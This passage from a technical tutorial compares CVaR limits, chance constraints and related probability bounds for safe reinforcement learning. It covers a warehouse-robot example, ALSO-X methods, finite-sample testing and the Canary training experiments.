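This is equivalent to the original limit. If a policy satisfies the inequality for some η, its CVaR is at most ℓ, because every η gives an upper bound. Conversely, a policy whose CVaR is at most ℓ satisfies the inequality with η = VaR. An acceptable policy can therefore fail the inequality if η is badly chosen, but an unacceptable one cannot pass as long as the expected value is exact. The running example passes at ℓ = 10 for any η between 1.2 and about 3.3.

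The simplest of their algorithms runs a batch of episodes with the current policy and then makes three changes:

- It raises η if more than a fraction ε of the episodes cost η or more, and lowers η if fewer do. This moves η towards the VaR of the current policy.
- It changes the policy to reduce the task's own cost plus λ/ε times the mean excess over η. Episodes that cost less than η have no influence on the safety part, and the others count in proportion to their excess.
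- It adjusts the weight λ as for an expected-cost limit, but compares an estimate of η + E[(C − η)+]/ε with ℓ.

The step sizes shrink at different rates, so the policy hardly changes while η settles, and λ hardly changes while the policy settles. Chow and colleagues prove that the policy converges with probability 1 to a locally optimal one, meaning that no small change would improve it, although a very different policy might be better. Their assumptions include a maximum episode length and the existence of a policy that satisfies the limit with some margin.

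Few episodes contribute to the safety part of each update. With ε = 0.05, a batch of 100 episodes and a continuous cost, about five episodes have costs above η once η is close to the VaR. For the warehouse robot, only about two do, because the cost of a scrape does not exceed 2.

### Adding the running cost to the state

An update that uses only complete episodes can be very noisy when episodes are long, so Chow and colleagues also give algorithms that learn at every step, using an estimate of the cost still to come. This estimate, like their chance constraint, requires the state to include the running cost.

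They track it with a variable s, which starts at η. Without discounting, s falls by the safety cost of each step, so it is the amount of the threshold left. At the end of the episode, the system incurs a final cost of λ/ε times the amount by which s is below zero. With η = 2, a scrape leaves the warehouse robot with s = 0 and no final cost. Knocking over a shelf leaves s = −18 and, for λ = 1, a final cost of 18/0.05 = 360. This happens in 2% of episodes, so the mean final cost is 7.2, and adding η gives the CVaR of 9.2.

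With a discount, the algorithm also divides s by γ at each step, so that the discounted final cost matches the excess of the discounted total. The CVaR limit and the bound on the violation probability then apply to the discounted episode cost.

For a chance constraint, the threshold ℓ is already known, so there is no η to learn, and the final cost is an indicator. Knocking over a shelf therefore adds the same amount whether the damage is 20 or 200, so making a violation less severe does not help satisfy the constraint. It does help under a CVaR limit, because every unit of cost above η adds to the CVaR.

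Chow and colleagues tested their CVaR algorithms on a problem of choosing online advertisements and report that the "worst-case revenue" stayed above a company's yearly target. In a CVaR constraint, this means the average revenue over the worst fraction ε of outcomes. A single outcome can still fall below the target, but the constraint limits the probability of this to at most ε.

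## Measuring and narrowing the gap between the CVaR bound and the true probability

For the warehouse robot at ℓ = 10, the buffered probability is 0.045, more than twice the true violation probability of 0.02. This gap depends on how severe the violations are. Suppose the shelves hold fragile goods, so that knocking one over costs 200 instead of 20. The violation probability stays at 0.02, but CVaR rises to 81.2, as calculated earlier, and the buffered probability rises to 0.416.

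### How severity widens the gap

At a cost of 20 per shelf, adding 25 scrapes to the 20 violations in 1,000 episodes brings their mean cost down to the limit, so the buffered probability is 0.045. At a cost of 200, the violations exceed the limit by 3,800 in total. Each scrape is 8 below the limit, so all 80 scrapes offset only 640, and offsetting the rest takes 316 incident-free episodes. The buffered probability is therefore 0.416.

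| Cost of a knocked-over shelf | Violation probability | CVaR at ε = 0.05 | Buffered probability at ℓ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.02 | 5.6 | 0.0225 |
| 20 | 0.02 | 9.2 | 0.045 |
| 22 | 0.02 | 10 | 0.05 |
| 42 | 0.02 | 18 | 0.10 |
| 200 | 0.02 | 81.2 | 0.416 |
| 492 | 0.02 | 198 | 1 |

The policy meets a CVaR limit of 10 only if the cost assigned to a knocked-over shelf is at most 22. If that cost is 492 or more, the mean cost over all episodes is at least 10, and the bound gives no guarantee.

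Hong, Hu and Zhang (2014), in *Conditional Value-at-Risk Approximation to Value-at-Risk Constrained Programs*, identify what the CVaR condition leaves out. In the notation used here, they start from the expression

(E[(C − η)+] − E[(C − ℓ)+]) / (ℓ − η),

which falls to P(C ≥ ℓ) as η rises towards ℓ. The buffered probability comes from the same expression without the term E[(C − ℓ)+], the mean excess over the limit. In the example, the full expression already equals the true probability at η = 2. It is (0.36 − 0.20)/8 = 0.02 if a shelf costs 20, and (3.96 − 3.80)/8 = 0.02 if it costs 200. Dropping the second term gives 0.045 and 0.495. (For a cost of 200, η = 0 gives the lower value of 0.416.) Roughly speaking, the CVaR bound is loose to the extent that violations overshoot the limit.

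A bound that reacts to severity can be useful when the costs measure real damage. The robot is then more dangerous among fragile goods, and a violation probability that stays at 0.02 does not reflect this. Rockafellar and Royset made the same objection to the ordinary failure probability of a structure.

The argument against the CVaR limit is that the designer required only that at most 5% of episodes cost more than 10, and only 2% do. A CVaR limit of 10 can even reject one policy and accept another that exceeds a cost of 10 more often. A policy that costs 200 in 0.3% of episodes and nothing otherwise has a CVaR of 12, so it fails. A policy that costs 11 in 4.5% of episodes and nothing otherwise has a CVaR of 9.9, so it passes, although its cost exceeds 10 in 15 times as many episodes.

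CVaR also depends on the scale of the costs. Jiang and Chen (2026), in *Tightening CVaR Approximations via Scenario-Wise Scaling for Chance-Constrained Programming*, point out that a chance constraint depends only on whether each outcome is above or below the limit. Multiplying an outcome's distance from the limit by a positive number therefore leaves the constraint unchanged but can change CVaR. This is a problem if the costs are rough scores. If we don't know whether a knocked-over shelf should count as 20 or 200, we can't tell whether the policy meets the CVaR limit. For the violation probability, we only need to judge that the shelf should count as more than 10. CVaR is therefore better suited to costs in real units, such as repair bills or minutes of downtime.

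### Yes-or-no costs and counts of unsafe steps

Severity plays no role if the cost is an indicator. For a failure probability p of at most ε, CVaR is p/ε, as shown earlier. If p is larger, every episode in the worst fraction ε is a failure, and CVaR is 1. Hence

CVaR = min(1, p/ε).

For an indicator cost, a CVaR limit d below 1 is therefore equivalent to p ≤ εd, an ordinary limit on the mean of the indicator. With ε = 0.05 and d = 0.5, the policy may fail in at most 2.5% of episodes. A limit of 1 or more, such as "CVaR at most 1 in the worst 5% of episodes", excludes no policy, since even one that always fails meets it.

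The formula also makes CVaR a poor training signal for such costs. With ε = 0.05, if an early policy that fails in half of its episodes halved its failure rate, the mean would fall from 0.5 to 0.25, but CVaR would stay at 1.

Now let the cost be N, the number of unsafe steps, and let p be the probability that N is at least 1. N is never smaller than the indicator of a failed episode, so its CVaR is at least min(1, p/ε), and a limit d below 1 again guarantees p ≤ εd. Under such a limit, the worst fraction ε of episodes contains every failing episode, so CVaR equals E[N]/ε and the limit is equivalent to E[N] ≤ εd. It is therefore exactly as conservative as the union bound. If every failure lasts 30 steps, a limit of d = 0.5 at ε = 0.05 guarantees a failure probability of at most 2.5%, but the limit is met only if at most one episode in 1,200 fails.

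A CVaR limit of 1 or more bounds the probability of having many unsafe steps in an episode, but not the probability of having any, since a policy with exactly one unsafe step in every episode has a CVaR of 1. If CVaR is at most 25 at ε = 0.05, at most 5% of episodes have more than 25 unsafe steps. Guaranteeing the same with Markov's inequality requires an expected cost of at most 1.3, which would rule out a policy with two unsafe steps in every episode even though it meets the guarantee.

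### Capping costs just above the limit

A possible way to narrow the gap is to cap the cost at ℓ. This restores the term that the CVaR condition drops, because (C − η)+ − (C − ℓ)+ is the excess of the capped cost over η.

Suppose the designer replaces every cost above 12 with 12. This doesn't change which episodes exceed the limit of 10, so a CVaR limit on the capped cost still guarantees the chance constraint. The robot's CVaR is now 6 and its buffered probability is 0.025, whether the original cost of knocking over a shelf was 20 or 200.

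The cap has to be above ℓ. If the cap is exactly 10, no capped cost exceeds the limit, and every policy has a CVaR of at most 10. The designer could instead require a CVaR strictly below 10, which holds exactly when fewer than a fraction ε of episodes cost 10 or more. But as with an indicator, the CVaR would be the same, here 10, for a policy that breaks the limit in 5% of episodes and one that always breaks it.

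When episode costs are capped at m > ℓ, a policy that incurs cost m with probability p ≤ ε and no cost otherwise has a CVaR of pm/ε. It can therefore exceed ℓ in up to a fraction εℓ/m of episodes and still meet the CVaR limit of ℓ. With ℓ = 10 and ε = 5%, that fraction is 4.2% for a cap of 12, 2.5% for a cap of 20 and 0.25% for a cap of 200.

A cap is less effective if many episodes end just below the limit. If a policy has a cost of 20 in 4% of episodes, 9 in 50% and 0 in the rest, its buffered probability is 0.44 without a cap and 0.12 with a cap of 12, which is still three times the true value of 0.04. A cap of 10.1 would lower the buffered probability to 0.044.

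Knowing which costs can occur tightens this bound, as it does Markov's. If the robot's only costs are 0, 2 and 20, raising the limit from 10 to 19 does not change which episodes count as violations, but it lowers the buffered probability from 0.045 to 0.36/17, or about 0.021, without any cap.

One disadvantage of capping is that the limit no longer reflects severity, so reducing the damage of a violation from 200 to 20 does not help a policy meet it. A designer who cares about both frequency and severity can put a CVaR limit on the capped cost to control frequency, and a separate limit on the mean of the original cost.

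Capping the cost also makes a convex problem non-convex. A solver may then get stuck, because small improvements to a severe violation leave the capped cost unchanged. This matters less for neural-network policies, whose training problem is already non-convex, but they too get no training signal from violations far above the cap.

### Bounds from the variance and from an exponential function

If a report gives only the mean and standard deviation of the episode cost, a reader cannot compute CVaR but can use Cantelli's inequality. Let μ be the mean, σ² the variance and a = ℓ − μ the distance from the mean to the limit, which must be positive. Then

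P(C ≥ ℓ) ≤ σ²/(σ² + a²).

The proof applies Markov's inequality to a squared cost:

1. For any b ≥ 0, an episode with C ≥ ℓ has (C − μ + b)² ≥ (a + b)².
2. The mean of (C − μ + b)² is σ² + b², so P(C ≥ ℓ) ≤ (σ² + b²)/(a + b)².
3. The right side is lowest at b = σ²/a, where it equals σ²/(σ² + a²).

For the robot, σ² is about 8.0 and a is 9.44, so Cantelli's inequality gives a bound of 0.082. This is looser than the Markov bound of 0.056, even though it uses the variance as well as the mean, because Cantelli's inequality allows negative costs. Its worst case here is a cost of 10 in 8.2% of episodes and about −0.29 in all others, which is impossible because the robot's cost is never negative.

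Cantelli's inequality works best for a cost that is high but steady. With a mean of 5, a standard deviation of 0.5 and a limit of 10, it gives an upper bound of 0.0099 on the violation probability, while Markov's inequality gives 0.5. The standard deviation has to be that of the cost across individual episodes. Papers often report the spread between training runs instead, which is usually much smaller because each run's result is an average over episodes.

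Any policy that Cantelli's inequality certifies also meets the CVaR limit at the same ε. Among all distributions with mean μ and variance σ², the highest possible VaR and the highest possible CVaR are the same number,

μ + σ√((1 − ε)/ε).

Rearranging Cantelli's inequality shows that its bound is at most ε exactly when ℓ is at least this number. The policy's own CVaR cannot exceed the worst case, so it is also at most ℓ. A more general result covers several constraints at once. *On Approximations of Data-Driven Chance Constrained Programs over Wasserstein Balls* (Chen, Kuhn and Wiesemann, 2022) credits Zymler, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) with proving that, if only means and covariances are known and the weights on the constraints are optimal, the worst-case CVaR condition is equivalent to the worst-case chance constraint.

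CVaR can meet a limit that Cantelli's inequality cannot certify. For the robot, the actual CVaR is 9.2, which is below the limit of 10, but the worst-case value from Cantelli's inequality is 12.9. The worst-case value is higher because the inequality must hold for every distribution with the same mean and variance, whereas CVaR uses the whole of the actual distribution.

The exponential bound is

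P(C ≥ ℓ) ≤ E[e^(λ(C − ℓ))],

where one may choose the positive number λ that makes the right side smallest. For the robot, the best λ is about 0.2, which gives the 0.285 found earlier. The bound is so high because the exponential function gives severe costs an enormous weight. Hong and colleagues derive the condition that it be at most ε from the CVaR formula, by replacing the excess (C − η)+ with an exponential function that is never smaller. This confirms that the condition is at least as strict as the CVaR limit.

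The following table compares the bounds at ℓ = 10. The last column gives the lowest limit each bound certifies at ε = 0.05 when a shelf costs 20.

| Bound | Shelf costs 20 | Shelf costs 200 | Either cost, capped at 12 | Lowest limit certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True probability | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 2 |
| Buffered probability | 0.045 | 0.416 | 0.025 | 9.2 |
| Markov | 0.056 | 0.416 | 0.040 | 11.2 |
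| Cantelli | 0.082 | 0.958 | 0.032 | 12.9 |
| Exponential | 0.285 | 0.985 | 0.061 | 17.3 |

Capping improves the bound from Cantelli's inequality so much that it becomes tighter than Markov's. With a cap of 12, the mean and variance are enough to certify the policy at a tolerance of 5%.

The exponential bound comes last in most of the table, but it can work very well when the cost is a sum of many small independent parts, because the mean of e^(λC) is then a product of simple factors, one for each part. Suppose a robot is unsafe with probability 0.001 at each of 1,000 steps, independently. The probability of 10 or more unsafe steps is about one in nine million. The Markov bound is 0.1 and the Cantelli bound is 0.012, but the exponential bound is below one in a million. The buffered probability would be closer, but estimating it by simulation would take many millions of episodes, while the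 exponential bound takes one line of algebra. The calculation is invalid if failures last for several steps, because the steps are then not independent.

### What the CVaR limit costs in optimisation problems

The comparison so far assumes a fixed policy. In practice the designer optimises the policy under the limit, and the performance lost by imposing the stricter condition matters most.

Hong and colleagues measured this gap in a portfolio problem where they could compute the exact optimum. An investor divides money among 10, 50 or 100 assets with normally distributed returns to maximize the expected return. The probability that the loss exceeds a level w must be at most ε. They compared the best portfolio under this chance constraint with the best under the corresponding CVaR limit, for 27 combinations of ε, w and the number of assets.

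| Assets | ε | w | Expected return with CVaR limit | Expected return with chance constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.485 | 0.495 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.185 | 0.259 |
| 50 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.232 | 0.467 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.128 | 0.425 |

The CVaR limit reduced the expected return by 2% in the best case and by 70% in the worst, but the slack in the probability hardly varied. For a normally distributed loss, VaR at ε = 0.05 is 1.645 standard deviations above the mean and CVaR is 2.063. The loss on a portfolio that just meets the CVaR limit therefore exceeds w with probability 0.02, which matches the reliability of about 98% that Hong and colleagues report for the third row. At ε = 0.10 and ε = 0.01, the violation probability is also about 40% of the tolerance. The reduction in return depends on how strongly the risk limit restricts the choice of assets, so we cannot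 infer it from the gap in probability alone.

If the designer is confident about the shape of the loss distribution, a larger tail fraction can close the gap. For normal losses, a CVaR limit on the worst 12.5% of outcomes is almost the same as a chance constraint at 5%. With any other distribution, the same CVaR limit may allow violations more than 5% of the time.

In Hong and colleagues' second example, where losses are skewed with a long tail, a lender divides loans among 50 borrowers and must keep losses within a limit with probability at least 95%. The CVaR constraint gave an expected return of about 6.6% and kept losses within the limit with probability above 98%. Their method raised the return to about 8.2% while still meeting the 95% requirement.

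Their method starts from the CVaR solution and adds back the missing mean excess in stages. At each stage, it replaces this term with its tangent at the current solution and solves the resulting convex problem to get the next solution. The tangent of a convex function never lies above it, so each condition remains conservative, and the return never falls from one stage to the next. With the full term instead of the tangent, every solution would satisfy the condition, because CVaR never exceeds ℓ + E[(C − ℓ)+]/ε. In the portfolio problem, the method usually took 5 to 20 stages. With 50 assets, ε = 0.05 and w = 0.10, it raised the average return from 0.232 to 0.465, close to the optimum of 0.467.

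### Closer approximations of the chance constraint

Another approach uses a convex problem to propose solutions but checks them against the true violation probability. Ahmed, Luedtke, Song and Xie introduced a method of this kind in 2017, now called ALSO-X after their initials, and came within 4% of the optimum in all of their tests. It searches for the best achievable value t of the objective:

1. Guess a value t.
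2. Among all decisions that achieve t, find the one with the lowest mean excess over the limit.
3. Compute how often this decision breaks the limit. If the probability is at most ε, try a more ambitious t, and otherwise a less ambitious one.

Jiang and Xie (2020), in *ALSO-X and ALSO-X+*, prove that the result is at least as good as the one from the CVaR limit if the costs are convex in the decision and the set of allowed decisions is convex. The advantage comes from step 3, which accepts a decision that meets the chance constraint even if its CVaR is too high.

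Step 2 can still select the wrong decision because mean excess depends on the severity of violations. Jiang and Xie (2023), in *ALSO-X#*, illustrate this with two decisions, four equally likely scenarios and a tolerance of one half. One decision breaks the limit by a wide margin in one scenario and is safe in the other three, so it is acceptable. The other breaks the limit slightly in all four. It has the lower mean excess, so ALSO-X always proposes it, rejects it and finds no solution. The CVaR limit finds the acceptable decision because the worst half of that decision's outcomes includes a very safe scenario that offsets the violation. Their improved method, ALSO-X#, uses the CVaR formula in step 2 and the true probability in step 3. It is never worse than the CVaR limit, even when the set of decisions is not convex.

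The ranking becomes less clear if the distribution is uncertain. In their work on Wasserstein balls, Chen and colleagues require the chance constraint to hold for every distribution within a set distance of the observed data. This distance is the least total effort needed to turn one distribution into the other, where effort is the probability moved times how far it moves. A decision meets the requirement exactly when moving the nearest fraction ε of the data points into the unsafe region would take at least as much effort as the distance limit.

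The CVaR version of this condition gives data points already inside the unsafe region a negative distance to its boundary, so the condition becomes stricter the deeper they lie. If the best decision leaves no data point in the unsafe region, the CVaR condition gives the exact optimum.

In other cases it can fail completely. Chen and colleagues give an example where the safety condition fails with some probability that no decision can lower. If this probability is between ε/2 and ε, the chance constraint can be met and ALSO-X finds the best decision as the data grow, but no decision meets the CVaR condition. In a related example with a probability below ε/2, the CVaR condition gives the optimum and ALSO-X finds nothing. They construct similar pairs for the union bound, so none of the three methods is always better than another. These worst-case examples don't show how often such failures occur.

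Jiang and Chen use CVaR's dependence on scale to make the CVaR condition less strict. They multiply distances from the limit by positive factors, which doesn't affect the chance constraint because it depends only on whether outcomes exceed the limit. For the robot with a shelf cost of 200, the worst 50 of 1,000 episodes are 20 that exceed the limit by 190 and 30 scrapes that are 8 below it, so on average they exceed it by 71.2. If we multiply the distance of every safe outcome by 16, the scrapes are 128 below the limit and the average becomes (3,800 − 3,840)/50 = −0.8, so the policy passes.

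This is pointless for a fixed policy, since anyone who knows which outcomes are safe can count the violations. It can help in an optimisation problem, because a convex problem stays convex when the factors are fixed. Jiang and Chen prove that suitable factors recover the exact optimum if the best decision keeps outcomes strictly below the limit with probability greater than 1 − ε. The worst fraction ε then always includes some safe outcomes, and large enough factors let these outweigh any excess over the limit. But the right factors depend on the best decision, which is unknown at the start, and finding them is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case.

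They therefore adjust the factors step by step and compare the result with the plain CVaR limit and with ALSO-X#.

| Test problem | Gain over CVaR: ALSO-X# | Gain over CVaR: scaled CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| Several constraints at once, 3,000 scenarios | 1.34% | 1.41% |
| Portfolio, average over all tolerances | 4.33% | 5.25% |
| Portfolio, ε ≈ 0.05 | 1.70% | 2.43% |
| Portfolio, ε ≈ 0.30 | 7.80% | 9.02% |

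The gains in objective value are much smaller than those of Hong and colleagues, perhaps partly because the random returns in this portfolio problem lie between 0.8 and 1.2, which keeps violations from being severe. Scaling also took longer than ALSO-X#, roughly 9 to 12 minutes on the problems with several constraints, compared with under 2 minutes. At a tolerance of 5%, a designer with problems like these would lose little by using the plain CVaR limit.

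## Checking the limits from a finite number of episodes

The bounds so far treat the distribution of the episode cost as known, but a designer has only a limited number of test episodes, and some limits take far more episodes to check than others. The test episodes should be independent runs of the finished policy that the designer did not use to train or choose it.

### Testing a violation probability

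Each episode either breaks the limit or does not, so the number of violations in n episodes follows a binomial distribution, however large the costs are. If a test of n episodes finds k violations, the exact binomial upper bound at 95% confidence is the largest violation probability at which k or fewer violations would occur in at least 5% of such tests.

With no violations, the bound p solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

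| Claim at 95% confidence | Episodes needed, with no violations |
|---|---|
| Violation probability at most 0.05 | 59 |
| At most 0.02 | 149 |
| At most 0.01 | 299 |
| At most 0.001 | 2,995 |

A policy whose violation probability is above 0.02 gets through 149 episodes without a violation less than 5% of the time.

Such a strict test also rejects many good policies. The warehouse robot's policy has a violation probability of 0.02, which is within the tolerance of 0.05, but it has only a 30% chance of completing 59 episodes without a violation. Longer tests that allow a few violations give the same confidence and reject this policy less often.

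| Violations allowed | Episodes needed to show "at most 0.05" | Chance that the robot's policy passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 30% |
| 4 | 181 | 70% |
| 10 | 336 | 92% |

The designer has to fix the number of episodes in advance, because adding episodes until the violation count is low enough to pass raises the chance of approving a bad policy above 5%. Testing many candidates also raises this chance. If 20 policies each break the limit in 5% of episodes, the chance that at least one of them passes the 59-episode test is 63%. To correct for this, the designer can test the chosen policy again on new episodes, or divide the 5% error rate by 20, which raises the requirement to 117 episodes per policy.

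Estimating the violation probability p precisely takes more episodes than showing that it is below a loose limit. The estimate's relative standard error is √((1 − p)/(pN)) for N episodes, or about 22% when p = 0.02 and N = 1,000. If there are 20 violations in 1,000 episodes, the upper bound on p is about 0.029, which satisfies a tolerance of 0.05 but not one of 0.02. When p = 0.001, the relative error with 1,000 episodes is about 100%, and reducing it to 10% takes about 100,000 episodes.

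### Rare costs that a sample can miss

Suppose that in one episode in 2,000 the warehouse robot also starts a fire, adding 1,000 to that episode's cost. This raises the mean cost by 0.0005 × 1,000 = 0.5, from 0.56 to 1.06. CVaR at ε = 0.05 rises from 9.2 to about 19.2, well above the limit of 10. But a sample of 1,000 episodes contains no fire with probability 0.9995^1000 ≈ 0.61, and in such a sample the policy looks about as safe as before.

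A sample with exactly one fire overstates both the mean, at about 1.56, and the CVaR, at about 29. The violation probability hardly changes, rising from 0.02 to 0.0205, and the binomial bound is valid whether or not a fire occurs during the test.

A larger sample would include this fire but could still miss rarer ones. For any number of episodes n, about 90% of samples miss an event that has probability 1/(10n) per episode. If costs have no ceiling, such an event can add any amount to the mean and to CVaR, so an upper confidence bound on either needs an assumption about costs that may not be in the sample.

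### What a known cap on the cost adds

The simplest assumption is that no episode can cost more than some amount b. Hoeffding's inequality then gives, with confidence 1 − δ,

E[C] ≤ sample mean + b·√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

If the sample mean cost is 0.56 and the cost per episode is capped at 20, it takes about 3,100 episodes to show at 95% confidence that the true mean is at most 1. With a cap of 200, it takes about 310,000 episodes, even if no test episode has a cost above 20.

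Thomas and Learned-Miller (2019), in *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk*, give an upper confidence bound for CVaR that also requires a cap. It applies to costs with atoms, unlike an earlier bound by Brown. The calculation uses a margin ξ = √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), with δ at most 0.5:

1. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true share of episodes above a cost level is at most ξ higher than the share in the sample, for all levels at once.
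2. The worst distribution that fits this condition comes from taking the cheapest episodes in the sample, a share ξ of the total, and raising their cost to b.
3. The CVaR of this altered sample is the bound. Its worst fraction ε consists of a share ξ at cost b and the costliest ε − ξ of the original sample. If ξ is ε or more, the bound is simply b.

For 1,000 episodes and 95% confidence, ξ is about 0.039. The upper bound on the robot's CVaR at ε = 0.05 is then 20, which the designer already knew from the cap. The next table gives the number of episodes needed to show that CVaR is at most 10, assuming the sample has exactly the same proportions as the running example.

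| Requirement | Episodes needed |
|---|---|
| CVaR at most 10, known cap of 200 | about 37 million |
| CVaR at most 10, known cap of 20 | about 303,000 |
| CVaR at most 10, after replacing costs above 12 with 12 | about 3,700 |
| Violation probability at most 0.05, tested directly | about 150 |

The third test still supports the chance constraint, but a designer who needs only that constraint should count violations instead.

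The CVaR bound is loose here because it allows for sampling error at every cost level. If the only possible costs are 0, 2 and 20, CVaR is at most 10 whenever a cost of 20 has probability at most 0.022. With the binomial bound, we can show that the probability is below this limit using about 12,000 episodes.

The original paper mistakenly states that the upper bound does not depend on the cap. Thomas (2020), in *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk Errata*, corrects this to say that it does not depend on the lowest possible cost. He also notes that the width of the paper's confidence interval grows as 1/ε as the tail shrinks, while the width of Brown's grows only as 1/√ε. Thomas and Learned-Miller's bound was still tighter in most cases in their experiments.

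*Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies* (2025) uses the same margin ξ and also requires a cap on costs for its upper bound. It extends the approach to samples from a substitute distribution, such as a simulator, if the designer can bound how far it differs from the real one. *Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk* (2018) covers costs without a cap, but assumes that the probability of very high costs falls quickly as costs rise, as it does under a normal distribution.

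### How many episodes inform each training update

Training also depends on estimates, usually from a much smaller batch of episodes at each update. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, compare three ways of training under a chance constraint. The first limits the mean of an indicator cost and the second limits CVaR. The third, a method they call Canary, uses Cantelli's inequality, which needs only the mean μ and variance σ² of the episode cost. Canary requires μ ≤ ℓ and

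(1/ε − 1)·σ² ≤ (ℓ − μ)².

Canary adds the running cost y to the state to estimate the variance step by step. A step with cost c raises the square of the total from y² to (y + c)², an increase of c² + 2yc. The mean square of an undiscounted episode cost is therefore the expected sum of these increases, and a training method can treat it like any other total cost.

To compare the limits, Tangri and Calliess use relative variance, the variance of an estimate divided by the square of the true value. Suppose a quantity is non-zero in a share q of episodes. Let R be its mean square in those episodes divided by the square of its mean there. The relative variance of its average over N episodes is

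R/(qN) − 1/N.

For an indicator, R is 1 and q is p, so this equals (1 − p)/(pN). Its square root is the 22% above. The three limits differ mainly in q.

| Limit | Episodes that contribute | Order of the relative variance |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | those that break the limit, a share p | 1/(pN) |
| CVaR | those that cost more than VaR, a share ε | 1/(εN) |
| Cantelli | those with any cost, a share f | 1/(fN) |

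If a designer tightens ε and the policy's violation probability falls with it, the first two relative variances grow without bound, but the third stays bounded provided f stays well above zero. The same orders apply to the gradient, which the learner uses to update the policy. The relative variances measured in the IcyLake task, described below, followed this pattern.

The result depends on several assumptions:

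- The cost limit and VaR are positive, and no episode cost has positive probability of equalling VaR.
- R stays below a constant that does not depend on p, ε or f.
- The mean and mean-square terms in the Cantelli limit do not almost cancel.
- The policy's distance from its limit stays in proportion to the part estimated from episodes. For the indicator, this means that p is a fixed fraction of ε. At the limit itself the true difference is zero, so its relative variance is undefined.

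The last assumption matters for CVaR. If costs are capped and the policy stays a fixed distance from its limit, the estimate of the CVaR constraint can become more accurate as ε shrinks, because CVaR and VaR both approach the highest cost. The estimate of the gradient does not improve in this way.

The analysis also starts from unbiased estimators that nobody can compute, because they contain the true mean. For the estimators that Canary uses, Tangri and Calliess prove that the bias in the constraint's value shrinks as 1/N and that, under one further assumption, the bias in the gradient shrinks at least that fast.

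More contributing episodes do not always give a better estimate. In 1,000 episodes of the running example, 100 have some cost and only 20 are violations, but those 20 account for 8.00 of the mean square of 8.32. So the relative error of the estimated mean square is 21%, almost the same as the 22% for the indicator. If the policy can also start a fire that costs 1,000, the error rises to about 140%. Canary has a clear statistical advantage only if ordinary episodes carry much of the information about the mean and variance, as when every step uses some energy. If costs occur in at most a fraction ε of episodes, even the theoretical advantage over CVaR disappears.

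### Violation rates in three simulated tasks

Tangri and Calliess trained each method so that at most 2% of episodes would exceed a cost limit ℓ. In EcoAnt, a four-legged robot runs forward on a limited battery, with ℓ = 150. In PointGoal, an agent moves to a target past hazardous areas, with ℓ = 100. In IcyLake, an agent crosses a 4 × 4 grid and incurs a cost of 1 for each visit to an icy tile, with ℓ = 5.5. They did not discount costs.

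The experiments compared Canary with PPO, which has no safety limit, and with three constrained methods. CPO limited the indicator, while CPPO and CVaR-CPO limited CVaR. Each method had 30 training runs per task. The table gives averages over the second half of training. A run counts as safe if its average violation rate in that period was at most 0.02.

| Task | Method | Violation rate | Safe runs | Reward |
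|---|---|---|---|---|
| EcoAnt | Canary | 0.002 | 100% | 81 |
| | PPO | 0.694 | 0% | 1,321 |
| | CPO | 0.030 | 0% | 203 |
| | CPPO | 0.048 | 3% | 48 |
| | CVaR-CPO | 0.038 | 0% | 123 |
| PointGoal | Canary | 0.011 | 87% | 4.0 |
| | PPO | 0.512 | 0% | 69.0 |
| | CPO | 0.060 | 0% | 12.1 |
| | CPPO | 0.045 | 47% | 7.3 |
| | CVaR-CPO | 0.015 | 87% | 6.4 |
| IcyLake | Canary | 0.016 | 87% | 0.67 |
| | PPO | 0.308 | 0% | 1.0 |
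| | CPO | 0.041 | 7% | 0.96 |
| | CPPO | 0.354 | 0% | 1.0 |
| | CVaR-CPO | 0.020 | 53% | 0.93 |

The methods with an indicator or CVaR limit had an average violation rate above 0.02 in seven of nine cases. This does not contradict the inequalities, because a CVaR limit guarantees a violation probability of at most 0.02 only if the policy's true CVaR is within the limit. A policy whose cost exceeds ℓ in 3.8% of episodes must have a CVaR above ℓ, so training failed to enforce the CVaR limit. The indicator limit is the chance constraint itself, so CPO's rate of 0.030 in EcoAnt shows that training did not enforce that limit either.

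Noisy estimates are one likely reason. Suppose an update uses 20 complete episodes and the true violation probability is 0.02. About 67% of such batches contain no violation, so the estimated probability is zero and the batch gives no direct information about how to reduce violations. A single violation raises the estimate to 0.05, more than twice the tolerance of ε = 0.02. An estimate of CVaR at the same ε depends entirely on the costliest episode in the batch.

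CPPO's result in IcyLake seems to have a more basic cause. Tangri and Calliess tried 12 settings there, and all ended with violation rates between 0.32 and 0.37, even when the weight on safety reached its maximum. They conclude that the CVaR penalty gave the learner no useful direction at this tolerance. In EcoAnt, stronger penalties helped at first, but the violation rate never fell below about twice the tolerance, and increasing the penalties further made training unstable.

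Canary often failed to meet its own limit too. At ε = 0.02, the Cantelli condition requires ℓ to be at least 7 standard deviations above the mean cost. The median distance was 6.1 standard deviations in EcoAnt and 5.0 in PointGoal, and no run in either task satisfied the condition on average. Violation rates were still low in both tasks because Cantelli's inequality is conservative, so a smaller distance was enough. In IcyLake, 22 of the 30 runs satisfied the condition.

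This margin lowers reward. In EcoAnt, Canary earned a reward of 81, while CPO earned 203 with a violation rate of 0.030. In PointGoal, CVaR-CPO had as many safe runs as Canary and a higher average reward, although the difference of 2.4 is only slightly larger than its standard error of about 2.1. The experiments do not show whether CPO with a tighter tolerance, such as 0.01, would have been equally safe while losing less reward.

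Tangri and Calliess also prove a worst-case bound on how far a training update can violate Canary's limits. The bound ignores estimation errors and contains the factor 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the cost discount. The experiments use γ = 1, which makes the bound infinite, so the evidence for Canary's safety there is empirical.

The violation rates come from episodes collected while the policy was still changing, so the final policy needs its own test. A policy with a true rate of 0.002 has a 74% chance of completing 149 episodes without a violation. At 0.016, which is also within the tolerance, the chance is only 9%, so the designer would need a longer test that allows some violations.

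### When a report assumes the shape of the tail

Tangri and Calliess show that it can be misleading to assume a normal distribution and calculate the violation probability from a reported mean and standard deviation.

| Task | Normal distribution predicts | Observed rate, relative to this prediction |
|---|---|---|
| EcoAnt | about 1 in a billion | 2 million times higher |
| PointGoal | about 1 in 10 million | 30,000 times higher |

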